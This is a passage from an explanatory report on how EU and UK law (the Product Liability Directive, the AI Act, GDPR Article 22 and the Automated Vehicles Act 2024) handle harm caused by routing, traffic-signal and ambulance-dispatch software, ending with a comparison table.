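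The directive's recitals, which explain how lawmakers meant the rules to work, state that information is not a product, but they also list the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system among the digital services the directive can cover. If a map shows a missing bridge as open, the company may argue that the error is only false information, while a victim's family may argue that it is a defect in the navigation software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The traffic-data example suggests that the new rules treat a navigation app differently, but no court has yet applied them to one.

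The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product defective. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, though this does little to help victims of a silent failure.

Another presumption applies when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If Mrs Lee, the patient in the traffic-light example, had lived in the EU, her family might get the signal vendor to disclose that its software counted an ambulance as one vehicle. But a 12% chance that the delay killed her wouldn't make the link likely, so her family could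 still receive no money.

The directive also helps someone in Paxson's position because another party's failure to put up a barrier doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can. Compensation covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not an hour in a traffic jam or a fright that causes no medically recognised harm.

### The AI Act and high-risk systems

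The EU's AI Act regulates systems to prevent harm, but it doesn't compensate people who are harmed. Its list of high-risk uses includes two that concern routing: AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, and AI that dispatches emergency services, sets their priority, or classifies emergency calls.

The dispatch entry clearly covers software that chooses which ambulance to send, provided it counts as AI. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a system that always sends the nearest vehicle might fall outside it. Adaptive signals are harder to classify. The recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as things that protect people or property but that the system can function without. A program that detects ambulances and gives them a green light would fit this description, but one that only reduces delay might not, even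 though its mistakes can also kill. An ordinary navigation app probably falls outside both entries, because it advises drivers and doesn't operate the road.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. They must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, once they establish a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. They wouldn't normally have to report a near miss or an ambulance that arrives late with no known effect on the patient.

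The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them, but this right doesn't cover systems in the road-traffic entry. If dispatch software sent Mrs Lee a distant ambulance, she could ask the ambulance service what part the software had played. She would have no such right under the Act if a traffic light held up the ambulance, even though the delay could be just as long.

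The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies and regulators more time to prepare, but it also lets cities buy dispatch software without these protections for another 16 months.

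### Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply to routing?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review.

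Most routing fails at least one of these conditions. A navigation app uses a driver's location, which is personal data, but the driver decides whether to take the route. An adaptive signal makes the decision itself, but it usually counts vehicles without identifying anyone. A ten-minute delay is also not normally as serious as losing a loan or a job.

Article 22 of the GDPR is more likely to cover automated ambulance dispatch, because the software may use the caller's address and symptoms, and its choice can decide whether the patient lives. The right to human review would still be of little use to someone in cardiac arrest. Article 22 doesn't apply if a dispatcher properly reviews the choice, but approving every suggestion without looking at it shouldn't count as review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a bank relied heavily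 on it, and a similar argument could apply when a dispatcher nearly always follows the software.

In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and Ola to explain several automated decisions about the drivers who work through their apps, including how the software assigned rides. Ride assignment affects a driver's income every day, so its effect is easier to prove than the effect of one slow journey on a patient.

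### The United Kingdom's duty-holders

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must accept responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives before the government authorises the vehicle. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. A person who may have to take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

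The government must also set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average human driver meets.

If a vehicle drives unlawfully or unsafely, the government can order changes, fine the company, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. It can be a crime for companies and responsible managers to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to identify the software error.

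The Act also requires the government to appoint safety inspectors. Much like the investigators who examined the Welsh railway failure, they investigate incidents to find and reduce risks, not to assign blame. So they can in principle look into an event in which nobody got hurt. But they still have to hear about it, and the Act doesn't guarantee them enough staff to examine every near miss.

Another part of the Act lets ministers require local authorities to publish digital records of road restrictions, such as speed limits and planned closures. These records could give every map supplier the same reliable information, but they would not cover sudden floods.

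Most of these rules need further regulations before they take effect, and the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The rules on duty-holders and inspectors cover only authorised self-driving vehicles, just as California's geofencing orders cover only driverless fleets. They would not cover a phone app that sent a human driver off a bridge, or a traffic light that stopped an ambulance. Britain's main product liability law, from 1987, doesn't clearly cover software sold without a physical product, and the new EU directive doesn't apply in Britain.

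### What each law reaches

The table covers cases where someone has discovered the part that software played. The EU entries describe the rules once they apply, and the UK entry describes the Act once it is fully in force.

| Law | A death | A delay of uncertain effect | A near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Possible compensation, if a court finds a duty and Section 230 doesn't apply | Usually nothing, unless the delay probably caused harm | Usually nothing, because there is no damage |
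| US product liability law | Possible compensation, if the software counts as a product | Usually nothing, for the same reason | Usually nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation if a defect caused the death, with help in obtaining evidence | Possible disclosure of evidence, but no compensation unless the link to an injury is likely | Nothing without an injury or other covered damage |
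| EU AI Act | An incident report if the system is high-risk, but no compensation | Possibly an explanation for emergency dispatch, but not for traffic signals | No incident report, though the duty to manage risks still applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possible rights over fully automated dispatch, but rarely over other routing | The same, if the decision had a significant effect | Unlikely to apply |
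| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Investigation and penalties for self-driving vehicles; insurers pay under the 2018 law | Possible investigation if a self-driving vehicle caused the delay | Possible investigation or enforcement, if a self-driving vehicle was involved |
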